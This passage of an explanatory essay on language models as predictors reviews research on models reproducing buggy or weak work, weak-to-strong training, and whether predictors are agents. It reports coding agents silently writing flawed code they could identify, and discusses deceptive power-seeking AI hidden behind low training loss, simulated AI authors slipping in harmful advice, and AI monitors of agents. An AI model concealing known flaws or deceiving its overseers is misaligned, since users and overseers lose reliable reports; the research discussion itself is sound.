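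These failures are good reasons not to trust a prompted assistant as a stand-in for weak students without checking it against real ones. They are weak evidence against janus's claim, which is about models optimized for prediction. The trained simulators matched students' behaviour better, but they were small and started from post-trained models. Scarlatos and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reproduced students' errors no more often than one with 3 billion. This could mean that size doesn't help, or that about 1,100 training conversations were too few for it to matter. A better test would train base models of several sizes on the same large archive of students' answers and compare their log loss on the weakest students. The Maia-3 experiments came close to this test for chess, but none of these studies ran it for schoolwork.

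## What follows for how language models are judged and trained?

A chatbot playing a weak student tends to show too much knowledge. Language models also make the opposite mistake, producing worse work than they could because the text they are continuing is poor.

### Poor work from a capable model

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports an early demonstration with Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Researchers gave Codex programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. The example solutions were either all correct or all contained subtle bugs, such as counting one item too many, that let a program run but made it give a wrong answer. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

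This is sensible behaviour for a predictor, because bugs in public code tend to be followed by more bugs. The growing gap could mean that larger models were better at detecting the existing bugs and predicting more of them.

Part of the growth, however, may occur because larger models solve more problems to begin with and so have more successes to lose. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, notes that larger Codex models still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones after the buggy examples. Suppose a small model solves 10% of problems after good examples and 8% after bad ones, while a large model solves 50% and 40%. The gap is 2 points for the small model and 10 for the large one, but both lose a fifth of their successes.

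The Codex researchers counted a model as capable of a task if a better prompt or a small amount of further training could get it to do the task. By that standard, a result from one prompt sets only a lower limit on what a model can do. janus criticized tests of GPT-3 on the same grounds, since they mostly counted correct answers to questions. But a model that fails with every prompt, and after further training, probably lacks the skill.

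Much stronger models still write worse code when they have bad code to follow. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested five coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run programs. They removed code from real software projects at places where programmers had once made a dangerous mistake, such as not checking whether data fits in the memory set aside for it, and had each agent write the missing piece. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. They then ran the completed code on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

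All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions fell from 91% to 42%. A general reminder to follow good security practice raised these figures to 100% and 68%, which still left a gap of 32 points.

The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the flaw. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them whether the code they had just written contained bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in about 70% of cases. Without that question, the agent that warned users most often did so in only 12% of its flawed solutions, and three of the five agents never did.

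Another experiment suggests that the agents copied particular patterns rather than inferring that the programmer was careless. The agents wrote a new web application in a folder that already held several unrelated ones. Their code was less secure when the existing applications had flaws that could also occur in the new one, but its security hardly changed when the existing flaws were all of other kinds. A predictor that had inferred carelessness should have made more mistakes of every kind. About three quarters of the agents' explanations cited similar code elsewhere in the project, which also fits copying, though a model's account of its choices may not give the real cause.

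These agents had also gone through post-training, and users often want new code to match the old, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about pure prediction than Codex's was. But it is just as good a reason not to judge a model by one prompt.

Sun and colleagues did not test whether the gap still grows with size. The closest later studies examine bugs a model may have memorized in training, rather than bugs in the prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), Guo, Ye and colleagues gave seven models the code leading up to a line that programmers had later corrected. Of the bugs the models wrote, 44% were identical to the original bug. In *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), code models of different sizes reproduced known bugs at similar rates.

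A similar problem occurs in mathematics. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 4 billion parameters continued solutions that a smaller model had begun. On problems the larger model could usually solve, it succeeded 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it took over near the end of a wrong solution. Half of those failures ended in the smaller model's wrong answer. When the smaller model's solution was correct, the larger model succeeded at least 93% of the time, so length alone did not cause the drop. Yet when the larger model was asked to find errors in the wrong solutions, about three quarters of the errors it pointed out were real.

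### Weaker than the people it learned from

A prompt that asks for an expert can produce a poor one, even with a perfect predictor. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this can happen.

In one case, the expert knew something that the training data leave out. For example, a stock trader with private information might buy before every rise and sell before every fall, so that she always makes a profit. A model learns from records of her trades and profits but not her information. If she buys as often as she sells, the best forecast of her next trade is 50% for each. Once the record shows a purchase, the model correctly predicts a profit, because she would not have bought unless she knew the price would rise.

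Now suppose a program generates trades by sampling from the model. The simulated trader buys or sells at random, so half of the trades lose money. But the model still predicts a profit after each one, because in its training data a purchase was always a sign that the trader knew something. Ortega and colleagues called this an auto-suggestive delusion in an earlier paper. Douglas and colleagues give an example from language models. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell", then treat the name as fact in later sentences, because people who name an author usually know who it was.

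The other problem arises when the model's training data mix good and bad players. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a three-round game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. A player who picks three diamonds always wins. A player who starts with a heart has an even chance of winning, whatever they pick afterwards. A player who starts with a diamond and later picks a heart always loses.

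The model learns from players who pick at random. Those who start with a diamond win only if their next two picks are also diamonds, which happens 25% of the time. Those who start with a heart win 50% of the time. So twice as many winners started with a heart as with a diamond. If we ask the model what a winner would play first, it correctly assigns a probability of 67% to a heart and 33% to a diamond.

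This is an accurate prediction but a bad way to play. If the simulated player does start with a diamond, it will go on to pick two more, because every winner who started that way did so. It could win every game by starting with a diamond, but it usually starts with a heart. Overall it wins

⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔

of its games. That is better than the random players, who win 37.5%, but worse than the one in eight who happened to pick three diamonds. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The simulated player chooses its first card as if a less competent player were going to choose the other two.

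A larger model would not solve either problem if the smaller one already predicts as well as the data allow. The records contain nothing that reveals the trader's private information, and two thirds of the winners did start with a heart. Otherwise, a larger model may still help by finding clues that the smaller one missed.

Further training on the model's own actions and their results helps because it changes the data. The new trading records contain purchases followed by losses, so the model learns that a purchase by the simulated trader is no evidence of inside knowledge. In the card game, a player who starts with a diamond now always wins. Each round of retraining on the simulated player's winning games doubles the odds of a diamond start, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and then 4:1. The player's win rate rises from 67% to 75%, 83% and then 90%. Douglas and colleagues prove that in games of limited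 length, repeating this leads to the best possible play if the model initially gives every move some chance.

Retraining corrects the simulated trader's false confidence but cannot supply the missing information, so the trader would still lose half the time. A small experiment with virtual padlocks had a similar result. A model learned from experts who knew the full combination, part of which changed from game to game. Retraining the model on its own attempts, labelled with whether they had worked, cut a measure of its false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate barely rose, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

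In another experiment, a small model learned noughts and crosses from all 255,168 possible games and then played to win against random opponents. Counting a draw as half a win, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it went second. But the measure of incoherence did not fall consistently, so the improvement may have had a cause other than reduced incoherence.

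Douglas and colleagues suggest that learning from its own outputs may be one reason post-training makes a language model more competent, but they did not test language models. Post-training also rewards good answers directly, so measuring how much learning from its own outputs contributes would take a separate experiment.

### Learning from a weak teacher

Much post-training relies on people's ratings of a model's answers, and people make mistakes. A model could learn to predict the ratings, including the mistakes, and give answers that raters would wrongly approve. It would then predict the raters accurately but do the task less well than it could.

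*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports experiments in which a small model took the place of the human raters. The researchers trained a much larger model, from the GPT-4 family, using the small model's answers as labels, though some were wrong. They then measured how much of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the larger model's accuracy with correct labels this training recovered. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the larger model would reach 90% with correct labels, reaching 75% with the small model's labels recovers half of the gap.

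The students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended on the task. On a range of standard language tests, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers. They usually recovered about 10% when learning to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like real post-training.

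The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, since in many cases a student agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right. Suppose a teacher answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the student agrees with it on 80. At most 70 of those agreements can be on questions the teacher got right, so the student must have copied at least 10 of the teacher's 30 mistakes.

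The students were all trained to predict the weak teacher's answers, but on questions where the teacher was wrong, larger students predicted those answers less well than smaller ones did. That is useful if the goal is correct answers, but it is some evidence against the claim that better predictors can also predict weaker agents better.

The amount of training may explain this. The researchers note that with unlimited data, a student should imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap, but their data was limited and their training was short. In terms of the mixtures described earlier, a large model may start with a high probability that the labels are correct answers and need many examples to lower it. In some experiments with a large difference in size, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as if it had learned the task first and the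 teacher's mistakes later.

The researchers reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers better than it matched the labels it had learned from. The change therefore made the student better at the tasks but worse at predicting the teacher.

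Whether a student copies a mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) uses a simple class of mathematical models to analyse students that can learn only certain patterns. Such a student inherits the part of a teacher's error that fits those patterns and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. A rater who often makes random mistakes may therefore do less harm than one who is usually right but has a consistent bias.

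*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates a student's average gain over its teacher to how far their predictions differ. A student that predicted its teacher perfectly would gain nothing. But the difference has to come from rejecting the teacher's mistakes, since a student can also disagree by being wrong. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), wrong labels given with high confidence do particular damage when the student later answers questions unlike those it trained on.

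More recently, AI agents have found much better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters on labels from one with 0.5 billion. The labels indicated which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after seven days of tuning existing methods, while the agents recovered 97% in five days.

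One of their methods, which recovered 78%, explicitly predicts when the teacher is likely to be wrong. It estimates the teacher's error rate on different kinds of questions, then uses Bayes' rule to combine each label with the strong model's own estimate. Suppose the teacher labels answer A as better, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such questions, A's combined probability is 27%, so the student is trained to prefer B. If the teacher is right 95% of the time, the probability is 83%, and the student is trained to prefer A. A good model of a weak teacher's errors can help a student avoid them.

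We don't yet know how widely these methods work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the runner-up made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried the Bayes' rule method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production system, any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents could also check their results against the correct answers any number of times during the search, but people supervising a model that knows more than they do would not have those answers.

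### Is the predictor itself an agent?

A meteorologist has goals, although the weather she predicts has none. Likewise, a language model's ability to predict the weather or people doesn't show whether the model itself has goals. To find out whether a predictor is an agent, we have to look at how it was trained and how it behaves.

janus argued that training a model purely to predict gives it no stake in what happens. If a model wanted to predict text accurately, we might expect it to make future text easier to predict, perhaps by steering a conversation towards something repetitive. It might also try to improve itself or avoid being switched off. But a base model does not generate rollouts during training, and the next passage is the same whatever it predicts. Training therefore never rewards it for influencing anything. On this view, the idea that someone with desires is behind all the characters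 is an extra assumption, for which janus had seen no evidence.

This argument is about what training encourages, and it doesn't prove what training will produce. Hubinger and colleagues list several things a capable language model might be, including a collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent that wants accurate predictions in the long run, and a deceptive agent seeking power. A deceptive agent could predict well for as long as doing so was useful to it, so a low training loss would not rule it out. Hubinger and colleagues still think a pure predictor is easier to obtain than a model with most other aims, because prediction is a simple objective.

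They also warn that a predictor with no goals could still be dangerous because of what it predicts. Suppose a user asks for a research paper from ten years in the future. If the model predicts that AI systems will write most papers by then, its best prediction is a paper that an AI system would write. If the model also predicts that some of those systems will have harmful aims, the paper might contain advice designed to serve those aims. The user may not realise that the simulated author is an AI. janus's upper limit offers less protection as models improve, because a more powerful predictor can portray a more capable and dangerous author.

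Hubinger and colleagues propose to reduce this risk by choosing prompts that make a human author more likely. But a prompt is only evidence of a human author, and it may be too weak, since a name or date at the top of a page can be false. It also has to outweigh the model's prior about who writes such text, which is changing. Sun and colleagues cite a report from Google that AI agents generate 75% of its new code, so a good predictor of recent code should often predict an AI author.

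In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different kind of predictor called Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and would be designed to explain the world instead of imitating or pleasing people. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use them to answer questions, with both tracking their uncertainty. A language model given a confused essay predicts more confused text, while a Scientist AI would aim to explain why the author wrote it and give its own probability that the claims are true. Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using such a system to check the actions of AI agents and block those that seem too dangerous.

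Someone can still build an agent around a predictor that has no goals. As Douglas and colleagues note, a program can query a model for what a capable agent would do next, carry out that action and repeat. A program could also query a Scientist AI for the action most likely to achieve some aim, and the combined system would then pursue that aim.

Today's leading models are much further from pure prediction. Post-training rewards a model for what it writes and does, so its outputs have consequences during training. Janus's argument therefore no longer applies. Even in early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a model trained on human feedback was still best described as a predictor.

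Douglas and colleagues' proof gives a further reason for doubt. Retraining makes a simulated agent more competent by moving the model towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The better this works, the less the model resembles a neutral forecaster. Marks and colleagues' coin experiment showed a small effect of this kind: a post-trained model's forecasts leaned towards the results that led to its preferred tasks. This is evidence that preferences can affect predictions, but not that the model makes long-term plans. Finding evidence of such plans would require testing how a model behaves when its actions can change what happens later.
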